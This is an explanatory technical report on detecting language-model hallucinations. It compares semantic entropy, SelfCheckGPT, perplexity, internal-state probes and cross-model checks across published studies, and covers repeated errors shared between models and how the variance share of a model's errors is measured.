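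Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. A language model split the texts into 150 factual claims, and the researchers found by hand that 45 were false. For each claim, the procedure was:

1. Have a language model write six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
2. Ask GPT-4 each question three times, giving it the text that came before the claim.
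3. Compute the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
4. Average the six results.

The average predicted which claims were false better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true, and better than a version of P(True) adapted to the task. However, using P(True) to remove the riskiest 20% or more of the claims left a slightly more accurate set than using the average did.

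The test is small, and claims about the same person are probably not independent. The method also requires many model calls. Each claim takes 18 new answers, so a biography with seven claims takes 126, plus the calls that extract the claims, write the questions and judge entailment. The method is therefore probably better suited to a few important documents than to every reply a busy agent sends. Writing good questions was the hardest step and the main source of errors, because some questions missed the point of the claim.

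### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy probes

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) also compares samples, but it checks the answer the user will see against each of the others, whereas semantic entropy treats all the samples alike. One version splits the answer into sentences and has a language model estimate how likely each sample is to contradict each sentence. If four samples contradict a sentence with probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the sentence's score is the average, 0.5. A reviewer can therefore see which sentence led to a flag. Semantic entropy gives one score for the whole question and may flag it even when the displayed answer agrees with most of the samples.

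Semantic entropy probes estimate semantic entropy with less computation than repeated sampling. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's internal activations while it generates a single answer. Developers train it to predict the semantic entropy that repeated sampling would have given. They need repeated samples only to create the training data, and afterwards the probe needs no extra answers. It does need access to the model's internal state, which customers of hosted APIs generally don't have.

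### Later comparisons

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a broad independent comparison, is less favourable to semantic entropy than the Nature paper. It tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, which included summaries, code and tool calls as well as questions. The full comparison used four open models. The table gives the average AUROC over all the datasets.

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
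|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Computing perplexity requires only the answer and its token probabilities. Perplexity is $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln p_t\right)$, where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens, so it is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the answer's tokens. In tests by Li and colleagues, it beat semantic entropy on average for every model, and on all seven datasets tried with the larger Llama-3.3-70B.

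Li and colleagues report that they trained the probe on labels for right and wrong answers, not on semantic entropy. It is therefore an ordinary supervised detector, and its figures are weak evidence for or against the original idea.

Some of the low AUROCs may still overstate how well the detectors work. Li and colleagues applied a rule for choosing the direction of each score, and none of their reported AUROCs is below 0.50. A detector that ranked wrong answers as slightly safer than right ones might therefore be reported at 0.52 instead of 0.48.

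They also timed the detectors with Llama-3.2-3B. Processing up to 100 examples took 4.5 seconds for perplexity and 444 seconds for semantic entropy. Drawing five extra answers per example took about 435 of those 444 seconds, so an operator who already samples answers for a vote could add the clustering with little extra computing time.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues at JPMorganChase, 2026) compares hallucination detectors on ten models, including GPT-4.1, and eight sets of questions. The paper's own detector needs only one answer. It computes the entropy of the model's prediction at each token and combines the average with the highest value. It beat semantic entropy in 72% of the 80 pairings of model and dataset, but in a ranking of 17 methods across all 80, the difference between the two was not statistically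 significant.

Their main table of results covers two of the ten models. Averaging over the eight datasets gives the following AUROCs for those two.

| Detector | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, with token probabilities | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, discrete | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Their one-answer detector | 0.66 | 0.68 |

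The methods performed about equally well on Llama-3-8B, but those that need less compute did clearly better on GPT-4o mini. The discrete version also did better than the version that uses token probabilities, so a customer who can't get those probabilities may lose nothing by counting clusters. Villani and colleagues used the same answers to build their detector's reference distribution and to test it, and they had compared 44 formulas for combining the entropies, so their own scores may be slightly too high. This doesn't affect the result for perplexity.

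GPT-4.1 is probably the strongest model in these comparisons, which don't show how well semantic entropy works on a frontier model from late 2026 or on one that reasons at length before answering. The discrete version should run on such models because it needs only final answers, but the AUROC of 0.790 from 2024 doesn't predict how well it would perform on them.

### One model, one dataset, opposite results

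*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) and Li et al. both tested semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B with questions from TriviaQA. Both used GPT-4o mini to grade the answers, but their results conflict.

| Detector | *The Illusion of Progress* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.79 | 0.91 |

An operator who read only one of these studies would choose the wrong detector for the other's set-up. The studies used different prompts and different numbers of samples (ten in one, five in the other). Li and colleagues also replaced the usual entailment model with one that worked with their software. *The Illusion of Progress* counted a model's refusals to answer as errors, while Li and colleagues left them out.

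Refusals can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a model says "I don't know" in six samples and guesses differently in the other four. The entropy is high, and if the graded answer is "I don't know" and counts as an error, the detector gets credit for finding it. But nobody needs a detector to notice a reply that says "I don't know". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models and found that the detectors flag such replies more often than confident errors. Gal also worked on the Nature paper. (Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for an error that no rewording of the question corrects, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in the Nature paper.)

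None of the published figures isolates the effect of refusals on the TriviaQA results, so how much of the gap they explain is unknown.

### The grader

Some studies grade answers by word overlap, a method that can change a detector's score more than any improvement to the detector. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, and studies often count a score below 0.3 as wrong. Suppose the question is which country has fado as its national music, and the reference answer is "Portugal". The answer "Fado is the national music of Portugal" shares only one of its seven words with the reference and scores 0.25. The grader marks this correct answer wrong because it is a full sentence.

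*The Illusion of Progress* compared word overlap with GPT-4o mini as a way to grade answers. On Google search questions answered by Mistral-7B, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.85 when graded by word overlap and 0.58 when graded by GPT-4o mini. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73. The abstract gives the fall for perplexity, the largest, as 45.9%, but this is relative to the lower score, and the fall is 31% relative to the original score.

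Three people then graded 200 of the Mistral answers. GPT-4o mini's agreement with the human grades was 0.72 and word overlap's was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers, because the researchers sought out many that GPT-4o mini and word overlap had graded differently. The Nature results don't depend on word overlap, because GPT-4 graded those answers.

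*The Illusion of Progress* also found that simple measures of answer length can match or beat semantic entropy. If a grader penalises long answers, a detector can score well just by flagging them. Villani and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1 nano as the grader, found that length performed much worse, with their one-answer detector beating it in 85% of pairings. Length is still worth including as a baseline because measuring it takes almost no computation.

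Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *BEACON*, report an AUROC of only 0.60 for semantic entropy, against 0.81 for a detector they trained themselves. Neither figure deserves much weight. They counted an answer as correct only if its similarity score against a reference answer exceeded 0.85, a threshold that a correct full-sentence answer could easily miss. Within single datasets, their detector scored between 0.54 and 0.75, below the 0.81 it reached on all of them combined. Error rates ranged from 27% to 85% across datasets, so a detector could gain on the combined test by recognising which dataset a question came from.

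Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a related problem in widely used benchmarks. A baseline that compared only texts, without using the model's internal state, got nearly perfect scores because of how the benchmarks were built. After controlling for this, they tested 22 methods on twelve open models, and most of the established ones performed close to chance. The consistent exceptions were two classifiers trained on the model's internal state, one of which they had designed.

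### Too few samples

The discrete version of semantic entropy underestimates the true value because a small sample misses rare meanings. Suppose a model's answers fall into three meanings with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, so the true entropy is 0.90. Five samples miss the rarest meaning 59% of the time, and the average estimate is about 0.67. With ten samples, the average is about 0.78. An operator who sets an escalation threshold using ten samples and later draws only five to save money would therefore unintentionally escalate fewer cases.

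In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how many meanings small samples miss. They drew 100 answers to each question, counted the distinct meanings, and compared this with the count from a smaller sample. The average error was 4.2 meanings with five answers, 3.7 with ten and 1.5 with fifty.

Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed, mostly from how many categories appear in it only once. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, use such an estimate to correct the entropy. They found that the estimated number of meanings can be used by itself to detect wrong answers at least as well as many leading methods.

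A more accurate estimate doesn't always make a better detector, though. Pan and colleagues' own correction raised the average AUROC from 0.67 to 0.69 with five samples, but with ten samples the uncorrected entropy did slightly better (0.70 against 0.69). This makes sense, because if small samples lower every score by a similar amount, the order of the scores hardly changes, and neither does the AUROC. (Their table also lists discrete semantic entropy separately from uncorrected entropy, with lower scores, although they define the two in the same way, so small differences in it may not mean much.)

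Going from five to ten samples raised the AUROC of uncorrected entropy by about 0.03. If that is typical, Li and colleagues' use of only five samples explains just a small part of the gap between their averages of about 0.60 and the 0.79 in the Nature paper.

### The task

Most of that difference probably comes from the tasks. Semantic entropy works best when an answer makes one short claim, as in a trivia quiz. In the tests by Li and colleagues, it scored between 0.71 and 0.79 on TriviaQA with all four models. With Llama-3.1-8B, it did little better than guessing on other tasks, scoring 0.51 on mathematics, 0.51 on answers based on retrieved documents and 0.52 on summaries.

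Long answers are hard to cluster. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem may use different steps, and two accurate summaries may choose different facts. Neither entails the other, so nearly every sample can end up in its own cluster, whether it is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by asking for one-sentence answers, even to mathematics problems, and by splitting biographies into claims. Li and colleagues asked models to reason step by step on mathematics problems and appear to have clustered the whole responses.

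Their way of weighting the samples may have made this worse. They describe converting the log probability of each whole answer into a weight, and they don't mention adjusting for length. If they didn't adjust, two long answers with log probabilities of −40 and −45 would get weights of 99.3% and 0.7%. With nearly all the weight on one answer, the entropy would be close to 0 however much the two disagreed.

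If the sampled answers to a multiple-choice question are just "B" and "C", an entailment model has almost nothing to compare. Li and colleagues replaced the letters with the text of the options for SelfCheckGPT, but they don't mention doing so for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy scored 0.55 on one set of science questions with Llama-3.1-8B.

An operator can avoid several of these problems by choosing what to compare. For a mathematics problem or a multiple-choice question, the software can extract the final answer and count exact matches without an entailment model. For a refund decision, it can compare the amount and the reason code and ignore the wording of the apology. The operator then needs semantic entropy only for short free text that can't be reduced to such fields, and claim-by-claim checks only for long documents.

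Published AUROCs for semantic entropy vary too much to predict whether it will work in a particular system. A team can find out by grading a few hundred of its system's answers by hand, counting refusals separately, and comparing how well semantic entropy, perplexity (where the API allows it) and answer length identify the wrong answers. With 50 wrong answers and 150 right ones, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.045, so a test of that size could distinguish a useful detector from guessing but might not separate two detectors whose AUROCs differ by 0.05.

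## Catching wrong answers that every sample repeats

Voting, agreement rates and semantic entropy can't flag a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens and tested whether consulting a second model helps. It does, but other studies have found that different models share more errors than this paper's results suggest.

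### What counts as a repeated error

Tan and colleagues asked each question once with greedy decoding and 15 more times at temperature 0.5. They had a language model grade the greedy answer, and they discarded refusals. When the greedy answer was wrong, they used entailment to compare all 16 answers in pairs. The error counted as repeated ("self-consistent", in their terms) only if all 16 meant the same thing.

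In one question, Tan and colleagues asked the model for the lightest of the widely used structural metals. The right answer is magnesium, but the model said aluminium every time. They found the same error in blogs and articles, so the model may have picked it up in training, but they can't confirm this without the training data.

A model can also repeat an error because it misreads the question. In an example from *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025), a model was asked "What is a third divided by a half?" It took "a third" to mean 3 and kept calculating 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6, with a semantic entropy of 0. The same paper lists low-entropy "errors" where the model was right and the reference answer or the grader was wrong, so counts of repeated errors probably include some right answers.

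The count also depends on the number of samples and the temperature. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, the number of repeated errors fell steeply over the first few samples and levelled off after about ten. Lowering the temperature can make an error more likely to repeat. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the wrong one 80% of the time at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ that rises to 94%, because halving the temperature squares both probabilities before rescaling them. The chance that all 15 samples are wrong is then 40%, compared with 3.5% at $T = 1$. Some errors that repeated in this study would therefore vary at temperature 1, the setting in the Nature paper on semantic entropy.

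Requiring all 16 answers to match is stricter than most escalation rules. An error that appears in 14 of 15 samples counts as varying here, but its agreement rate is 93%, so a rule that accepts answers above 80% agreement would accept it.

### Larger models and repeated errors

The table shows how many errors of each kind nine models made on TriviaQA.

| Model | Repeated errors | Varying errors | Share of errors that repeat |
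|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

From the smallest to the largest model in each family, varying errors fell by more than 60%, while repeated errors at least doubled. Repeated errors peaked at 7 or 8 billion parameters and were 21% to 26% below that peak in the largest models. The smallest models probably repeat few errors because they seldom give any answer 16 times in a row. On SciQ, a set of science questions, repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly as models grew.

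All nine models date from 2024, so these figures can't tell an operator what share of a current frontier model's errors repeat.

### What the detector scores show

Tan and colleagues then tested error detectors on repeated and varying errors separately, using the same number of each. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ:

| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
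| Average log probability of the answer's tokens | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True), asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained on the model's internal state | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.46 follows almost entirely from how the researchers chose the errors. They selected errors on which all the samples agreed, then tested a detector that relies on disagreement. If every repeated error scores 0, an error can tie with a right answer but never outrank one, so the AUROC is half the share of right answers that also score 0. If 92% of right answers score 0, the AUROC is 0.46. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy's AUROC on repeated errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

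The drop in the probe's score is more informative because the probe reads the model's internal state and doesn't compare samples. The drop suggests that, inside the model, repeated errors look more like right answers than varying errors do.

The share of errors that repeat also limits a detector's overall score. The overall AUROC is the average of the detector's scores on repeated and varying errors, weighted by how common each kind is. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.52 on repeated errors and 0.92 on varying ones. Its overall AUROC would be 0.90 if 5% of errors repeated, as with the smallest Llama model, and 0.79 if 32% did, as with the largest. The same detector may therefore work less well after an operator upgrades to a better model.

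### Consulting a second model

A second model can expose a repeated error if it gives a different answer. Tan and colleagues counted how often five other models gave the same wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated. The overlap ranged from 5.4% with Llama-3.1-70B on TriviaQA to 28.7% with Qwen2.5-14B on SciQ.

A second opinion may catch fewer than 71% of repeated errors, because the study counted an overlap only when the second model gave the same wrong answer all 16 times. If it gave that answer in 13 of 15 samples, the study recorded no overlap, but an operator who asked it once would probably see the two models agree. Even when the second model gives a different answer, that answer may also be wrong.

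Tan and colleagues built a detector called a cross-model probe. The second model, or verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer but doesn't write anything. A small classifier, trained on answers labelled right or wrong, turns the verifier's internal state into an error score $s_V$. Another classifier does the same for the first model, giving $s_M$, and the final score is

$$(1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V.$$

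They chose the weight $\lambda$ on validation data, but a weight of 0.5 also worked well with every verifier they tried. With that weight, if the first model's probe gives 0.2 and the verifier's gives 0.8, the combined score is 0.5.

With Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier, the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's repeated errors on SciQ rose from 0.79 to 0.87. When the training questions came from TriviaQA instead, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83. A larger verifier helped much more. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen verifier raised the AUROC only from 0.825 to 0.836, while Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the larger model answering more questions correctly, and less from it making different mistakes.

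The probe needs labelled answers and access to both models' internal states. Customers of hosted models could in principle set $\lambda$ to 1 and use only the score from an open-weight verifier, which needs just the text of the answer.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a method that requires no training. They have a second model compute the perplexity of the first model's answer, which is high when the second model assigns the answer's words low probability. In their example, Llama-3-8B confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns that token a low probability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this method had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. But on TriviaQA with source passages, Llama-3-8B's own perplexity had an AUROC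 of 0.885, compared with only 0.772 for Qwen's perplexity on the same answers. They didn't test repeated errors separately.

Operators who can see only text can compare sampled answers across models. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) drew two answers from each of five models instead of ten from one. For example, if a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another but only 0.60 to other models' answers, resampling the same model gives a disagreement score of 0.05, while comparing across models gives 0.40.

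Among the 5% of answers on which a model varied least, the gap between these two scores was significantly larger for wrong answers than for right ones. The cross-model score also improved the AUROC on a factual test from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the method works best when a question has one correct answer. Models can disagree on a summary because the same text can have many good summaries.

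Asking the first model to review its own answer is cheaper but probably less useful. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured whether ten frontier models apply a concept the same way when writing and when judging. In a clinical test, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes. Ten models is a small sample, but a model that misunderstands a concept could well repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its work.

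### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

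The 60% is compatible with the 28.7% that Tan and colleagues found, because the two studies divide by different totals. Suppose one model gets 100 questions wrong. A second model gets 45 of those wrong and gives the same wrong answer as the first on 27. The second model shares 27% of the first model's errors, but when both are wrong they agree 60% of the time. An operator who wants to know what share of the first model's errors a second model would miss needs the 27% figure.

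Newer models share errors too. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10, about twice as many as expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 and chose the same wrong option on 6, too few to rule out chance. All four models tested got the same six questions wrong, though the answer key may be faulty for some of those.

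Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

$$\mathrm{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If the first model accepts 10% of false claims, the second accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims pass both models. If the first model also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, 5% pass both.

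They trained probes on the internal states of 15 open models to judge claims. Choosing two models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but had little effect on how many false claims both accepted. The share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

The formula helps explain this. With error rates of 10% and 5%, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers shared errors from 2.9% to 2.2%. Halving the first model's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers them to 2.0%. A more accurate checker from the same family may therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another company. This fits the cross-model probe, where larger verifiers helped most.

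### Adding more models

Using a whole panel of models brings less benefit than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

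Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation. At the same correlation, adding more judges could never raise the result above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select the right answer.

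In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) looked at how often every model fails on the same question. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%) wrong, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%.

Multiple-choice tests can hide how often models fail together on the open questions that customers ask. Every model was wrong on 10 of 79 GPQA questions when the answer options were removed. With the options restored, at least one model got each question right, probably because with dozens of models and only four options, at least one is likely to guess right. Even when all the models fail, they may give different wrong answers, and that disagreement would still alert an operator.

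### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method is most useful if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

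Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another and accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and each was right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as we would expect if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs. Some programs that failed together came from different universities.

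About half the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so people working separately make the same mistakes there. Language models may share mistakes even more, since they also often learn from the same web pages.

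Two limits of the experiment affect the comparison. Each program produced 241 results per input, most of them intermediate, and the researchers counted a failure if any one was wrong. Two programs could therefore fail on the same input with different wrong results, which comparing their results would reveal. Knight and Leveson also stress that they tested only one application. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than theory predicts, but don't claim that it never works.

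The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with the method again because language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing many versions of a program, which used to be a major obstacle. But lower costs don't make the versions fail independently.

### Rephrasing the question

Rephrasing a prompt changes its words but keeps its meaning, so it can reveal errors caused by a particular wording, which resampling the same prompt cannot. Kim, Gal and colleagues tested wrong answers with 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings, and separated the errors that at least one variation corrected from those that none did. This classification was fairly stable after about ten paraphrases.

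Few paraphrases fixed even the correctable errors. For the median question with such an error, only 17% of paraphrases got a right answer from a Gemma model and 13% from a Llama model. If each paraphrase had an independent 13% chance, ten would produce at least one right answer about 75% of the time. An operator would then see some disagreement, but a vote would usually still choose a wrong answer.

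*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) shows that changing the prompt can alter many of a model's answers without affecting its overall score. On Med-HALT, a medical test, one model's accuracy stayed close to 29% across prompts, but its answer changed on 52% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the same model was right only about 20% of the time, yet its answer changed on only 23% of the questions. Rephrasing the prompt would therefore leave most of its wrong answers on that test unchanged.

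One of their questions is about treating a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama-3-8B switched between answers, while its instruction-tuned version always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Similarly, on 28% of the GPQA questions in Ding's study, GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to every participant who asked, even though their prompts differed.

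Asking the opposite question can catch some of the errors that survive paraphrasing. Gorbett and colleagues pair opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, which anyone can see without knowing the answer. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error. After correcting for models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the test. It misses the rest because a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one doesn't contradict itself.

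### Checking against an outside source

If every available model has learned the same false claim, comparing their answers won't reveal it. The operator needs a source that doesn't depend on the models, such as a database, a current policy document or a person who knows the subject. Ganesh and colleagues recommend outside fact-checking for persistent errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends using better models or grounding answers in sources rather than seeking consensus.

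For a fact such as a return period, it is safer to have ordinary software extract the number from the model's answer and compare it with the product's entry in the policy database than to rely on giving the model a document. Kim, Gal and colleagues found that errors that persisted across every rephrasing were the hardest to correct, even with outside knowledge. Ganesh and colleagues found that retrieving documents reduced errors overall but added a new source of variation, because rewording the question can change which documents the search returns.

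The support agent that learned an old returns policy answers 60 days instead of 30. It gives the same wrong answer in ten samples and for ten paraphrases of the question. A second model that learned from the same web page also answers 60, but one that didn't might answer 30 or 14, and that disagreement would give the operator a reason to check. The operator can then find the correct answer in the database entry, provided someone has kept it up to date.

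| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Answers that change between draws | Any error the model repeats | Several samples |
| Rephrasing | Errors that depend on the wording | Errors that persist under every wording | About ten paraphrases that keep the meaning |
| Second model | Errors the second model doesn't share | Errors both models make | Another model, preferably a more accurate one |
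| Outside source | Any error the source contradicts, even if every model makes it | Questions the source doesn't cover, and its own mistakes | A reliable, current record |

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) calls agreement between models weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data, but calls disagreement strong evidence that something needs checking. The researchers found their first silent error when a second model, which they had tried only to save money, disagreed with a translation their system had already accepted.

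## Judging whether a model's errors vary or repeat

Disagreement between samples can expose an error only if the error changes from one sample to the next. An operator with a few hundred labelled questions can measure how often errors change this way. Two studies from 2026 measured this on public benchmarks, and their results seem to conflict. One found that errors vary more when a model reasons for longer, and the other found that turning reasoning on makes wrong answers more alike.

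### Bias, variance and the variance share

Statisticians split a model's error into bias and variance. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and drawing more samples does not remove it. Variance is the scatter of individual samples around that average.

To average multiple-choice answers, write each one as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If $p_a$ is the share of samples that choose option $a$, and $c$ is the right option, then measuring error by squared distance gives

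$$\underbrace{2(1-p_c)}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p_c)^2 + \sum_{a \neq c} p_a^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{1 - \sum_a p_a^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

The variance share is the variance divided by the error. Suppose a support agent answers three questions about return periods ten times each:

| Ten samples | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 3 with one wrong answer, 3 with another | 1.20 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 55% |
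| 1 right, 9 with the same wrong answer | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

For all three questions together, the share is the total variance divided by the total error, or 1.02/3.20 = 32%.

The last two questions have the same variance but very different shares, because the model is usually wrong on one and usually right on the other. A high share therefore doesn't mean that the wrong answers differ from one another. If the model gave the same wrong answer in 10% of samples and the right answer in the rest, the share would still be 90%.

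When each run either passes or fails, variance's share of the error is the chance that a failed run would pass if rerun. A question with pass rate $p$ has error $1-p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, so its share is $p$. Over many questions, the share is the average of $p$, with each question weighted by how often it fails.

Two runs per question are enough to estimate this share. In the earlier example of 500 questions asked twice, 140 pairs had exactly one right answer and 60 had none. That makes 260 wrong answers, 140 of which were paired with a right answer, so the share is about 54%.

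### Longer reasoning goes with a larger share

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the variance share, which they call "error-incoherence", for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They tested the models on GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected, with at least 30 samples per question.

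The researchers used a different measure for each type of task. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a logarithmic version of the decomposition, and the squared-distance version gave the same pattern. For programming, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed. Open-ended safety questions have no answer key, so the researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured only how much those numbers varied across replies.

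On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples came from ten prompts with different worked examples, each sampled three times. Some of the variance on these benchmarks therefore comes from changes in the prompt and would not appear if an operator repeated an identical prompt.

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by average reasoning length and found that the share of error due to variance rose with length for every frontier model and task they measured. In programming, the share rose with the number of actions the agent took. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same share at a given reasoning length, even though the larger ones made fewer errors.

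Question difficulty could explain this trend, because models reason longer on harder questions. Suppose a model always gets the same 95 of 100 easy questions right and the other five wrong, perhaps because the answer key is faulty. Its variance share is 0%. If it gets each of 100 harder questions right half the time, its share is 50%. The length of the reasoning doesn't cause this difference.

Hägele and colleagues also compared sampled answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length for that question. Variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain that result.

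The comparison still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes variation. On some questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one answer and a long one several, whichever model is reasoning. Early confusion may also make a run longer and its answer less predictable. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget instead, the share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Asking a model to think more is therefore unlikely to make its errors much more variable.

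An unusually long run is a reason to sample the question again, but it's weak evidence that the answer is wrong, since the two halves were about equally accurate. Length is more informative across different questions. In Althoubi's tests, shorter output predicted a right answer with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 on the MATH-500 competition problems, and 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice tests.

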